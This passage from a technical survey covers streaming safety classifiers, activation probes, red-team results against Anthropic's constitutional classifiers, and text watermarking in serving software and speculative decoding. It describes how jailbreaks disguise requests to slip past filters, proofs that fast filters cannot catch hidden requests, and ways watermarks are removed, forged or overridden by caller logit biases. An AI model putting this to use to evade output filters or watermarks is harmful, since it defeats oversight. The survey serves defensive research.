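Suppose a guard wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and its errors are independent. A harmless answer of 400 tokens then has a 33% chance of being cut off. Reducing this to 0.05% would require an error rate of about one in 800,000 tokens. In practice, neighbouring tokens tend to get similar scores, so errors cluster and cut off fewer answers than this calculation suggests.

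A provider therefore has to set the threshold using whole conversations. It can run the guard on many harmless ones, record the highest score in each, and choose a threshold that only an acceptable share of those scores exceed. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds, one for their prompt classifier and one for their answer classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within limits on false alarms. One of those limits was 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from a public collection.

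The software can also require more than one high score. Qwen3Guard raises a flag only if two tokens in a row look unsafe. In the example with independent errors, this would cut the risk of a false stop from 33% to 0.04%, though the real gain is smaller because errors cluster. Averaging over a longer stretch suppresses isolated errors better but can miss very short harmful answers. Lenin and colleagues point out that test sets hardly reveal this weakness because they contain few such answers. Their English guard stops an answer after one token with a score of at least 0.975, or after two in a row with at least 0.70. Their multilingual guard needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag an answer of one or two tokens.

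### Learning to judge unfinished text

Most training data has labels only for complete answers. Sharma and colleagues gave every prefix the label of the whole answer, as Yang and Klein did for guided decoding, so the score at each token predicts the label of the whole answer. During training, they gradually replaced each token's score with the highest score so far. This matches how the software uses the scores, because once a high score has stopped an answer, a later low score can't restart it.

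A forecast can be a poor reason to stop, however. Suppose that two answers start with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them later becomes harmful. Ordinary training pushes the score for that paragraph towards 50%, although nothing in it is objectionable. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, address this by giving each token's error a weight proportional to

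$$e^{\bar z_t/\tau},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the classifier's logit for "harmful", averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 1. An error at a logit of 2 then counts about 400 times as much as one at −4. The classifier can call the shared paragraph harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless answer is expensive.

Zhao and colleagues instead looked for the token where harm begins. For each prefix of an unsafe answer, they had several models write continuations. They marked the first prefix for which at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the prefix itself unsafe. They then tested the finished guard on 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. Its first flag fell within that sentence in 86% of cases, and in those cases an interface that held back one sentence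 would have hidden the harmful text. Reasoning traces, which are longer and less orderly, were harder, and the guard detected unsafe content in them within 128 tokens in about two thirds of cases.

Other systems differ in the labels they use. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) adds token-level labels for 29,000 prompts and answers, *PGuard* (2026) labels segments, and *NExT-Guard* (2026) needs no token-level labels. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) returns to forecasting and trains its guard to estimate the expected harm of likely continuations. The guard can then intervene earlier, but it also stops some answers because of text the model might never have written.

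A guard can also learn to classify answers by their prompts alone. In the first training set for HaloGuard 2.0, an open guard from the startup Astroware AI, 98% of the unsafe answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could do well without using the answer. When Lenin and colleagues tested the guard on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one harmful, it classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. They then trained a copy on 106,043 more answers, in which every safe answer had a harmful counterpart of similar length and vocabulary. Averaging the weights of the two models cut false alarms on six benchmarks from 1,465 to 912.

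### Reading the model's own activations

A separate guard has to reprocess text that the main model has already read or written. A linear probe avoids most of this work by using the main model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

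They also trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Its errors differed from the classifier's, so averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone.

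This makes a probe useful as a first stage. The probe scores every exchange, and only suspicious ones go to a classifier that needs more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also discusses this arrangement. But only someone who runs the model can read its activations, and a probe trained on one model's activations doesn't transfer directly to another model.

### How well the main systems work

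Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model wrote them. Both were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. In an automated test with chemical-weapons questions, the guarded model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded one. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations (0.38 percentage points).

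The best-known result of that work comes from an earlier prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Human testers attacked it for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on most harmful questions in a field. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty programme for the first generation did find one.

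Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and finally used a probe as the first stage. In the last version, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score weights the probe's logit at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. In the table, a serious attack is one that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

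| System | Added compute, relative to the older design | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The large reduction in compute is convincing. Anthropic puts the final system's added compute at roughly 1%. The improvement in security is less certain because testers found so few serious attacks. At the rate for two classifiers in sequence, they would be expected to find 1.7 in 198,000 queries, so finding one is no evidence that the probe made the system safer. Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the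 new architecture accounts for little of that drop.

Researchers usually compare open guard models by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful answers found. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged 83.7 on seven English test sets when it read complete answers. It scored only slightly lower, 81.8, when it judged them token by token, which makes it possible to stop an answer early.

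HaloGuard 2.0 has only 0.8 billion parameters and averaged 83.6 on six of these sets, compared with 81.0 for the best streaming Qwen3Guard. However, the comparison favours HaloGuard because Lenin and colleagues built their second training set partly from its errors on the same six benchmarks, although they excluded the test examples. Its error rates also differed widely between benchmarks. On WildGuardTest it missed 30% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 5% of safe ones, while on Aegis 2.0 it missed 8% and wrongly flagged 27%. Some of these errors are due to wrong labels in the benchmarks, to which Lenin and colleagues attributed 19% of the 3,107 errors they reviewed from an intermediate version.

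HaloGuard takes an average of 0.37 milliseconds per token when one Nvidia H100 chip checks 64 answers at once. Each round of checks still takes 23.7 milliseconds, so HaloGuard falls behind if the model writes more than about 42 tokens a second for each user.

### Gating compared with guided decoding

Guided decoding has to score many candidates at each step, though *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) reduces the computation by running the large model once per position and only a small network for each candidate. The software also has to wait for these scores before it can draw a token, while a gate can run in parallel with the model. A provider can therefore use a larger classifier in a gate without slowing the answer down.

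A gate with a buffer can use the next 40 tokens to determine whether to show the current one, whereas guided decoding has to predict where each candidate will lead. A gate that simply stops leaves the user with a fragment, but guided decoding can steer the model towards an acceptable answer.

Redrawing gives the user a complete answer, but how far back the software goes affects which answers get through. Suppose half of a model's answers have a risky opening that leads to a flag nine times out of ten, and the other half are never flagged. If the software discards flagged answers and starts again from the beginning, the risky opening appears in about 9% of the answers that get through, as it would under ideal guided decoding. If the software keeps the opening and redraws the ending until the answer passes, the risky opening still appears in 50%, which is the same distortion that grammar masks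 cause.

### What a filter outside the model can miss

The exchange classifier was a response to attacks in which the model disguised its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Disguises can also make the model less capable. Under two attacks that hid both request and answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Because the two attacks differed so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

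A gate can fail because it is not running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors. Checks after the answer can reveal misuse that a gate missed, though too late to stop it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, have Claude assess each conversation after it responds. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, with a false positive rate of 1%.

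Some limits would remain even with perfect training. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can recognise all harmful prompts. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. The model has time to solve a puzzle that hides a harmful request, but a much faster filter doesn't, so it can't tell the prompt from a harmless one. They also construct a model and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model.

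Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs are contrived, but note that attackers have exploited cryptographic weaknesses that once seemed equally artificial. The theorems rule out a general guarantee for filters without access to the model's internals. They don't show how often a particular filter will fail on an ordinary model, and they don't apply to probes, which read those internals.

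Some filters rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. Ball and colleagues show that these filters can also fail if some watermark survives the same kinds of rewriting, because a hidden instruction could then survive in the same way.

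## What must serving software expose for these interventions to work?

A streaming gate needs only the text a model has written and a way to stop generation. The other interventions need access to the sampling step. A ban or a green list adds numbers to the logits without reading them. Aaronson's rule and SynthID-Text's tournament need every token's probability to pick the next token.

| Intervention | Access to logits | Earlier tokens | State for each request | Secret key |
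|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bias or ban | Write | None | None | No |
| Grammar mask | Write | All | Parser's position | No |
| Guided decoding | Write, and read to shortlist tokens | All | Second model's intermediate results | No |
| Green list | Write | Last few, or none for a fixed list | None | Yes |
| SynthID-Text | Read and write | Last few | Windows already used | Yes |
| Aaronson's rule | Read, plus control of the draw | Last few | Windows already used | Yes |
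| Streaming gate | None | All | Classifier's intermediate results | No |

The watermark key has to be stored where callers can't read it, which in practice means the server's own configuration. A caller who could read the key could test any text for the watermark and also forge it.

### The logits processor

Open-source software meets most of these needs with a function called a logits processor. In Transformers, a Python library for running open models, this function receives two tables at every step, each with a row for every text in the batch. The first table holds the IDs of all tokens so far, and the second holds the scores, with a column for each token in the vocabulary. The function returns a table of new scores, as Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* documents.

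Google DeepMind and Hugging Face, the company behind Transformers, released SynthID-Text as such a function in October 2024, according to *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024). The developer supplies a list of keys, one for each layer of the tournament, and the number of tokens to hash together. The documented example has nine keys and hashes five tokens, the candidate and the four before it. The function also stores the windows it has used so that it can leave repeated ones unmarked.

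This interface gives a processor no control over the random draw. The processor can instead run Aaronson's race itself and set every logit except the winning token's to minus infinity, so the sampler always picks that token.

### Batches that change at every step

In an ordinary Transformers call, all the texts in a batch start together, and each row belongs to the same text until the end. On a busy server, this would make short answers wait for long ones. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, instead gives a finished request's place to a new one at the next step, so a row may belong to a different customer's text from one step to the next.

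vLLM's *Logits Processors* describes the older of the server's two interfaces. Before every step, the server gives each processor a list of the requests it has removed, added and moved. Suppose requests A, B, C and D occupy four rows, A and C finish, and E arrives. The server puts E in A's row and moves D into C's. It may then swap the first two rows for efficiency, making the order B, E, D. A watermark that did not record the swap would compare B's windows with E's history, so it would mark some repeated windows and leave some new ones unmarked.

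The newer interface, described in vLLM's *Custom Logits Processors*, gives every request a numbered slot that it keeps until it finishes. The processor receives the logits together with a list showing which row belongs to which slot. It can also read each request's tokens directly from the GPU's memory. The server sends no notice when a request ends, so a processor has to overwrite everything in a slot when the next request takes it. Otherwise, one customer's banned words could be applied to the next customer's text. vLLM warns that the interface may still change.

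Either way, the operator chooses the processors when starting the server. A request can carry settings for a loaded processor but can't add a new one. This suits a provider's watermark, because the code and the key stay on the server.

SGLang, another open-source server, lets the caller send the processor along with the request. SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* explains that this works only if the operator started the server with a particular option. The option is convenient for researchers testing a new scheme on their own server. A company with outside customers has good reason to leave it off, because it would let strangers run code on the server. The company also couldn't enforce a watermark this way, because callers could leave the processor out. A green list with a context window needs the earlier tokens, but SGLang's example function has no separate input for them. NVIDIA's Dynamo, a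 common interface for several servers, passes both the tokens and the logits and has an adapter for SGLang.

### What a processor costs

vLLM publishes no measurements of how much time a processor takes, but a rough estimate is possible. With 256 requests in a batch, a vocabulary of 150,000 and four bytes per number, the logits fill 154 megabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip can read and rewrite that much memory in about 0.1 milliseconds. A 30-layer tournament that went through the whole table once per layer would take about 3 milliseconds. If the model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, a step lasts 20 milliseconds, so that would be a noticeable delay. Running the tournament only on the tokens that survive truncation makes it much cheaper.

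A watermark can slow a server more by making the GPU wait than by adding arithmetic. Servers save time by preparing the next step on the CPU while the GPU computes the current one. A watermark that copies each new token to the CPU for hashing forces the GPU to wait. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* describes a redesign that moved most of the server's bookkeeping to the GPU, which raised output from 16,000 to 25,000 tokens a second. That test used a tiny model on a very fast chip to make the bookkeeping a large share of the work, so the gain for a large model would be much smaller.

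vLLM also skips the whole processing stage for batches in which no request needs it. A provider that marks all text by default never gets this saving.

### Why the order matters

The documentation for the older sampler in vLLM lists its steps in this order:

1. Remove tokens outside the caller's allowed list, then remove banned words.
2. Run the processors that can change which token is most likely, including the caller's logit bias.
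3. Apply penalties for repetition.
4. Divide the logits by the temperature.
5. Run the processors that can't change which token is most likely.
6. Apply top-k and top-p.
7. Draw a token.

A green list can change which token is most likely, so it runs at step 2, before the temperature. Dividing by the temperature at step 4 then scales the bias along with the model's logits. In the weather sentence, with "overcast" and "sugary" on the green list and δ = 2, "overcast" has a probability of 80% at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ the effective bias is 4 and the probability rises to 95%, while at $T = 2$ the effective bias is 1 and the probability falls to 58%. If the software added the bias after the temperature, the probability would be 73% at $T = 0.5$ and 77% at $T = 2$. A provider that tunes δ at one temperature and adds it at step 2 therefore gets a more damaging mark at lower temperatures and a weaker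 one at higher temperatures.

Truncation can have an even stronger effect. With top-p at 0.75, the unmarked model keeps both "grey" and "overcast". If the bias is applied first, "overcast" alone exceeds 75%, so truncation removes "grey" and the sampler can only pick "overcast". If truncation is applied first, both words survive and "overcast" gets 82%.

Distortion-free watermarks need the final probabilities, after temperature and truncation. vLLM's older sampler has no place for a processor after step 6, so the watermarking code has to read the caller's settings, apply them itself, pick a token and ban all the others. If it ran Aaronson's race on the raw logits, the caller's temperature would have no effect on the text. This is easier in the Transformers library, where temperature, top-k and top-p are also logits processors and the watermark can run after them.

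Filters also have to run before a distortion-free watermark. If the race has already chosen a token and a filter then bans it, no token is left. If the filter runs first, the watermark can't select a banned token, because a token with zero probability can't win the race or enter the tournament. With a green-list watermark, the ban can come before or after the bias, because adding 2 to minus infinity still gives minus infinity.

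At a temperature of zero, a green list can still leave some trace because its bias sometimes makes a green token the most likely one, as it would here with "overcast", but a distortion-free watermark leaves no trace because only one token has any probability.

One example of this problem is Anthropic's warning that six of its older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may lose the mark at non-default settings. Reduced entropy explains the loss at extreme settings, such as top-k with $k = 1$. But the warning covers every non-default setting, and lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95 only reduces the entropy of the weather sentence from 1.29 to 1.26 bits. Perhaps the servers for these models handle unusual settings in a separate routine that omits the mark or applies it at the wrong point. Newer models may need no warning because they don't accept other settings.

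### What a hosted API gives its callers

Customers of a hosted model can't install a logits processor. Depending on the provider, they may be able to set a logit bias, see the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, and turn the provider's own watermark on or off, as in OpenAI's API.

A logit bias would be enough to implement a fixed green list if the API accepted a bias for half the vocabulary. If the list depended on the preceding tokens, the caller would have to send a new request for every token.

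A caller's bias can also counteract the provider's filters. No bias can override a hard ban, but guided decoding might lower a risky token's logit by only 2.3, and OpenAI's API accepts biases of up to 100. A provider that uses guided decoding has to limit the caller's bias or prevent it from outweighing the filter.

*A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, by Dara Bahri and John Wieting of Google DeepMind, gives two reasons why commercial APIs don't let customers add their own watermark to the logits. Allowing this would take considerable engineering and create a security risk. Researchers showed in 2024 that logits from an API can reveal parts of a production model. A model computes its logits by multiplying its internal state by its final layer's weights, so each set of logits carries some information about those weights.

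Probabilities can also reveal a watermark. If an API reported them after the watermark had raised those of the green-list tokens, these tokens would stand out. By default, vLLM reports log-probabilities from before any processor has changed them, but the operator can change this setting.

### Marking text without seeing the logits

Bahri and Wieting designed a scheme for callers who can only request text. The caller asks for several short continuations, uses a secret key to pick one, appends it to the text and asks again.

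Suppose four requests return "grey all day" twice, and "overcast until noon" and "windy by evening" once each. The caller's software hashes every run of four or five tokens in each continuation with the key, which gives a pseudorandom number for each run. It adds up the numbers for each continuation and converts the sum into a score $u$ that is uniform between 0 and 1. It then picks the continuation with the largest value of

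$$u^{m/c},$$

where $m$ is the number of requests and $c$ is how often that continuation came back. With scores of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the values are $0.6^2 = 0.36$, $0.9^4 = 0.66$ and $0.4^4 = 0.03$, so "overcast until noon" wins. This is Aaronson's rule applied to phrases, with the share of requests, $c/m$, in place of the probability that the caller can't see.

Bahri and Wieting prove that the scheme is distortion-free if the pseudorandom numbers of different continuations are independent. When several continuations share a run of tokens, the software counts it for only one of them to bring the scheme closer to that condition. Bahri and Wieting acknowledge that strongly correlated phrases can still violate the condition.

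The detector needs only the key and the text. For single-token continuations, Bahri and Wieting also derive a lower bound on the probability that a marked text of $T$ tokens scores higher than an unmarked one:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 1/(3T\lambda^2\alpha^2)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\log m}\left(\frac{m}{m+1} - \frac12\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average entropy among the sampled candidates. With 200 tokens, 16 candidates and one bit of entropy, the bound is 0.88.

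The scheme generates many more tokens than it keeps. With 16 candidates, a 400-token answer requires generating 6,400 tokens. Shorter continuations make the mark stronger but require more rounds. The scheme fails if the provider already uses Aaronson's rule without added randomness, because identical requests then return identical text, leaving no alternatives to choose from.

If the provider's own mark leaves enough variety in the output, the two marks can coexist, and each company can test for its own key without knowing the other's. Bahri and Wieting point out that one company can also nest several keys of its own. If it selects single tokens, with two candidates per key, the selection works much like SynthID-Text's tournament.

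An option that takes less computation is to request one answer, have a small model paraphrase it several times and keep the version with the highest score. However, the paraphrases share many phrases, which weakens the watermark. Other methods rewrite a finished text directly. Bahri and Wieting describe one that replaces words with synonyms and another, PostMark, that picks a set of words to suit the text and has a language model rewrite the text to include them. Both change the distribution of the text, and PostMark often makes it considerably longer.

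### Marks inside open weights

Whoever runs the server decides whether to use a sampling hook. In Transformers, the SynthID watermark is an optional argument, so a developer who publishes a model's weights can't make users watermark their output unless the watermark is built into the weights.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) builds a green-list watermark into the model's final layer, which multiplies the internal state $h$ by a matrix $U$ to produce the logits. Replacing $U$ with $U + \Delta W$ adds $\Delta W h$ to the logits at every step. The added matrix $\Delta W$ is the product of three others. The first places contexts with similar meanings close together, the second uses that placement to select from a fixed set of green lists, and the third raises the logits of the tokens on the selected list. Because $\Delta W$ has the same shape as $U$, the published model contains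 no separate component that a user could remove.

The selection is a blend, so several lists can be partly active at once, and counting green tokens would lose some of the signal. The detector instead compares how likely the text is under the marked model and the original one, averaged over its tokens. On 200-token continuations of news articles from Llama-2-7B, it found over 99.9% of marked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. An older method that always favours the same tokens found about 87% at a similar perplexity.

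The developer has to keep the original final layer secret. Anyone who had it could subtract it from the published one to find the mark, or use it in place of the published layer. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The detector also has to run the model. No formula converts the detector's scores into a false positive rate, because typical scores for unmarked text depend on who or what wrote it.

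People often modify open models after downloading them. Bakshi and colleagues found that compressing the weights to four or eight bits hardly affected the watermark. After they fine-tuned the Llama model to follow instructions, the detector still found the watermark in all the news continuations but in only 70% of answers to instructions, which are the main use of such a model. Further training on about 60 million tokens of web text weakened all four watermarks they tested, though OpenStamp's held up best.

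They also tried replacing the final layer with random values and retraining it. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity was 352, compared with 15 for the marked model. That is reassuring about this attack, but an attacker has little reason to use it, because training the existing layer further also weakens the mark.

### Models that do not write from left to right

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, in an order that depends on the text. At each step, the model gives a probability distribution for every blank, and the software fills in some of the blanks. The token to the left of a blank may not exist yet, so the software often can't compute a green list based on the preceding tokens.

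One earlier solution, by Gloaguen and colleagues, averages over the tokens that might end up in the neighbouring blanks, which takes extra computation at every step. Another, DMARK, also favours tokens that would make an existing right-hand neighbour green. It needs a table covering every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, which nearly doubles peak memory use.

*LR-DWM* (Raban, Fetaya and Chechik, 2026) uses two keys instead. The left neighbour, if it exists, determines one green list with the first key, and the right neighbour, if it exists, determines another with the second. The software adds δ for each list that a token is on. The detector checks every token against both neighbours and scores it 1 for two matches, 0 for one and −1 for none, so unmarked text averages zero.

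Only half of these checks can carry any signal, because in each pair of neighbouring tokens, only the one sampled later was chosen with the other taken into account. The detector can't determine which was sampled first, so it has to count both checks. Compared with a detector that knew the order, this lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, the same loss that TextSeal's two keys cause.

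The method adds very little time or memory. On the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA, at a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, the marked text had a perplexity of 3.3, the same as with DMARK. With the averaging method it was 6.1, partly because that method requires random sampling, which makes this model's text worse even without a mark. Raban and colleagues generated 300 tokens in 300 steps, so their test gives little evidence about how well the mark works when the model fills many blanks at once, which is the main attraction of diffusion models.

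*Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (Daniel Zhao, 2026) describes a watermark that doesn't depend on neighbouring tokens. A secret key assigns each token to several counters and determines whether it raises or lowers each one. The detector compares the final totals with a secret target. During generation, the software estimates these totals from the tokens already in place and the probabilities for the blanks, then favours tokens that bring the estimate closer to the target. It can favour a token early on and disfavour it later, once the token's counters are high enough. The totals don't depend on the order of the tokens, so the detector doesn't need a record of how the model filled the blanks. The work is preliminary, and its main results are theorems about distortion, false positives and edits.

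For either method, the serving software has to expose the tokens on both sides of each blank and the distributions for the blanks themselves. Ordinary logits processors and streaming gates both assume that the text grows only at its end. Streaming gates can still work with a model such as LLaDA if it fills in text block by block and the gate checks each block once it is finished. Raban and colleagues ran LLaDA in blocks of 25 tokens.

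## What happens to marks and filters when a small model drafts the text?

A large model needs little more time to compute logits for eight positions than for one if the tokens at those positions are already known. Speculative decoding uses this. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, the large model processes the whole draft in one pass, and the software keeps the tokens that pass a test. *Speculative Decoding* found that running the large model takes most of the time and drafting takes little. Every rejected draft therefore wastes some of the large model's computation.

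### The acceptance test

Suppose the next word can only be "grey" or "overcast". The small model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the large model gives them 60% and 40%. The software draws a word from the small model's distribution, $q$, and keeps it with probability

$$\min\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right),$$

where $p$ is the large model's probability for the same word. It always keeps "overcast", which the large model considers more likely than the small one does. It keeps "grey" with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%.

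After a rejection, the software draws a replacement from the leftover distribution. This contains only the words to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the small model does, and each word's chance of being drawn is proportional to the difference $p - q$. Here only "overcast" qualifies, so it always replaces a rejected "grey".

"Grey" then appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, and "overcast" with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. These are exactly the large model's probabilities. A worse drafter makes the text slower to produce but doesn't change its distribution. In this example, the software keeps 80% of drafts. This is the overlap of the two distributions, calculated by taking the smaller of $p$ and $q$ for each word and adding them up.

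When the small model drafts several tokens, the software tests them in order. At the first rejection, it adds a replacement and discards the later tokens, because they were drafted to follow the rejected one. If it keeps them all, it draws one extra token from the large model's distribution. Each round therefore adds at least one token. A newer procedure, block verification, tests the draft as a whole, so it can keep an unlikely token if a likely one comes later. Sander and colleagues cite speed gains of 5% to 8% over testing one token at a time.

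### Why the replacement token is hard to mark

The drafts themselves can easily carry a watermark. The software runs Aaronson's race with the small model's probabilities as the speeds. To mark a replacement, it could run the race again with the same keyed values and the leftover probabilities as the speeds, but this distorts the output. The problem doesn't appear with two words, because the leftover distribution then contains only one. Sander and colleagues use an example with three:

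| | Small model | Large model | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| overcast | 30% | 40% | 25% |
| windy | 10% | 40% | 75% |

If the draft is "grey", the software rejects it two times out of three, and "windy" should then replace it 75% of the time. If the software reuses the draft's keyed values to choose the replacement, "windy" replaces it 86% of the time. The draft model gave "overcast" three times the probability of "windy" and still didn't pick it, so the keyed value for "overcast" is probably unfavourable, which also puts it at a disadvantage as a replacement. Overall, "windy" appears 44% of the time and "overcast" 36%, although both should appear 40% of the time.

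### The conflict between mark and speed

The software could instead watermark both models' distributions and apply the acceptance test to the results. Under Aaronson's rule, each marked distribution puts all its probability on one word, so the software accepts a drafted word only if the rule picks the same word from both distributions. In the three-word example, this happens 55% of the time if both picks use the same keyed values, compared with 60% for the ordinary test. If the software marks only the large model's distribution, the rate falls to 28%.

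Hu and Huang (2024), in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, prove that when the vocabulary has more than two tokens, no method can both reproduce the marked distribution exactly and keep as many drafted tokens as ordinary speculative decoding for every pair of models. The theorem covers watermarks that leave the probabilities unchanged when averaged over keys. Suppose one key raises a token's probability more in the large model than in the small one, and another key does the opposite. The differences cancel in the average, but under each key the two models' distributions overlap less, so the software rejects more drafted tokens.

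A provider that wants to keep the speed can apply the ordinary acceptance test and replace rejected tokens using fresh random numbers, as one of Hu and Huang's two algorithms does, but the replacements carry no mark. In Meta's tests with eight drafts per round, the last token of each round made up about 37% of the text, and nearly all of these last tokens were replacements rather than bonus tokens.

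A second key can mark the replacements without lowering the acceptance rate. In the original TextSeal, Sander and colleagues use one key for drafts and another for replacements, and SynthID-Text can do the same. But combining the scores for both keys weakens detection, as it does with TextSeal's coin flip. Scoring replacements with the drafting key not only adds noise but also pulls their average below that of unmarked text. On Meta's score, they averaged 0.84 per token, compared with 1 for unmarked text, because drafting with that key had picked other tokens over them.

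A provider that wants to keep the full mark can apply the test to the marked distributions, as Hu and Huang's other algorithm and OpenAI's textGrain do, but this slows generation.

### A keyed coin for acceptance

*Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) objects that Hu and Huang treat a mark as either exactly preserved or lost. The paper instead measures a mark's strength by how much entropy the key removes. By this measure, a method can reach full strength without reproducing one particular marked distribution.

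When drafts and replacements each have a key, the only randomness left is in the decision to keep or reject a draft. He and colleagues also use a key to compute the random number for that decision, so keys determine the whole text. The acceptance rate stays the same because the test works equally well with a keyed number as with any other random number.

The detector can also recalculate this number. If it is low, the software probably kept the draft, so the detector uses the score for the drafting key. If it is high, the detector uses the other key's score. The detector can still choose the wrong key because the exact cutoff, $p/q$, depends on probabilities it doesn't know. When a 68-million-parameter model drafted for Llama-7B, the extra information improved detection without reducing the number of tokens per round. At 200 tokens, the detector performed nearly as well as one that always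 knew the right key.

The drawback of using Aaronson's rule with a keyed coin is that the same prompt produces the same text every time. The paper by He and colleagues leaves open how to extend its method to watermarks that keep some randomness, such as textGrain, which Li later worked on at OpenAI.

The large model can also check several drafts for the same position, which gives it more chances to accept one but more candidates to process. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) reports better detection and higher acceptance than Hu and Huang's algorithms for drafts of one to four tokens. The tests used two pairs of models, each with a 7-billion-parameter model checking the drafts.

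### TextSeal2's second race

TextSeal2, which Meta published in October 2026, solves the replacement problem with one key and at the ordinary acceptance rate. Sander and colleagues run a second race on the unfinished parts of the losers' lanes, which AutoMark's rule for repeated windows also reuses.

Suppose the lanes for "grey", "overcast" and "windy" are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2 long. At the small model's speeds, the words finish in 0.5, 3 and 2 units of time, so "grey" becomes the draft. By then "overcast" has covered a distance of 0.15 and "windy" 0.05. Suppose that after "grey" the large model would continue with "and" 60% of the time and "with" 40% of the time, and that their lanes at the next position are 0.7 and 1.2 long.

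The second race determines whether to keep the draft and which token to add. Each outcome's speed equals its probability under the ordinary procedure. That procedure rejects "grey" with probability 2/3 and then picks "windy" with probability 3/4, so the speed for "windy" is 2/3 × 3/4 = 0.50.

| Outcome | Remaining lane | Speed | Finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "grey" with "overcast" | 0.75 | 0.17 | 4.5 |
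| Replace "grey" with "windy" | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.3 |
| Keep "grey", add "and" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Keep "grey", add "with" | 1.20 | 0.13 | 9.0 |

"Windy" wins and replaces the draft. The remainders behave like fresh lanes, so each outcome wins with exactly the right probability, and the software doesn't need a separate random draw to decide whether to accept the draft. With eight drafts, the race includes every position at which the round could stop, at speeds calculated from block verification.

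A replacement token still tends to have a high keyed value, so the detector can read its mark with the same key it uses for drafted tokens, without knowing where each round ended. In Meta's tests, the last token of a round had an average score of 1.34, compared with 1.42 for drafted tokens that were kept.

Some watermark signal is still lost because the keyed values for a discarded draft's context windows can't be reused in the same answer. Those values influenced where the round stopped, so if one of the windows recurs, the software has to use fresh random values. About 9% of TextSeal2's tokens came from fresh values, including tokens at windows that would have repeated anyway.

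### Detection and speed on Qwen3.5-9B

Meta's researchers also ran this comparison, again with a version of textGrain they had rebuilt from OpenAI's report. The models answered everyday questions, with Qwen3.5-0.8B drafting eight tokens per round for Qwen3.5-9B. The detection rates are again for 200-token answers at a false positive rate of 0.1% and equal variety. The last column gives the average number of tokens added per pass of the large model.

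| Scheme | Without drafting | With drafting | Tokens per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | | | 2.74 |
| SynthID-Text, second key | 89% ± 3 | 50% ± 2 | 2.75 |
| TextSeal, second key | 81% ± 1 | 71% ± 2 | 2.77 |
| AutoMark's copula, second key | 91% ± 3 | 60% ± 2 | 2.73 |
| textGrain, second key | 89% ± 4 | 67% ± 4 | 2.75 |
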